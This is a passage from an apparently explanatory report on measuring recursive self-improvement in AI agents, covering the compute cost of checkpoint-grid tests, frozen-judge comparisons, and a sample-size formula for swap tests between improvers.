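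Two features of the test make it harder to detect a difference between the groups. The original run ended at 0.778, so all these scores may be near the limit of what this kind of rewriting can achieve on those tasks. The final scores also come from the same evaluations the loop used to choose between rewrites, so selection noise may have raised both groups' scores. Only separate benchmarks would show which group produced the better agents.

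### What these tests cost

Testing the grid of saved parts takes fairly little compute because nothing has to be retrained. The developer has to save the tasks and the evaluator as well as the policy, then generate four sets of answers and grade each set two or three times. The work grows quickly with more checkpoints, and ten saved versions of each part give 1,000 combinations and 100 sets of answers. Developers can reduce this by testing only a sample of the combinations, as Miconi and Channon did with their creatures.

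The grid also works when one model serves as both policy and judge, because the developer can load an early copy of the model as the judge. A frozen-judge comparison takes much more compute, since it requires a second training run with a separate copy of the judge.

A long swap test requires several runs for each improver, and small differences need a great many. For a standard test with a 5% threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference,

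runs needed per improver ≈ 16 × (standard deviation between runs / difference to detect)²

If the standard deviation between runs were 0.01, detecting a difference of 0.01 would take about 16 runs with each improver. Detecting a difference of 0.002, the gap in the AIDE² test, would take about 400. The six runs in that test already involved about three times as many rewrites as the original eight-day run. Srikanth and colleagues say a decisive test would be prohibitively expensive.

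A developer can use less compute by copying the system at several points in a run and letting each improver work on a copy from each point for just one round. Comparing results from the same starting point removes the differences between starting systems, so the developer may need fewer runs. But a short test measures only the immediate gain. An improver that spent its first round building better tools might look worse than one that made quick fixes, even if it would have been ahead after five rounds.
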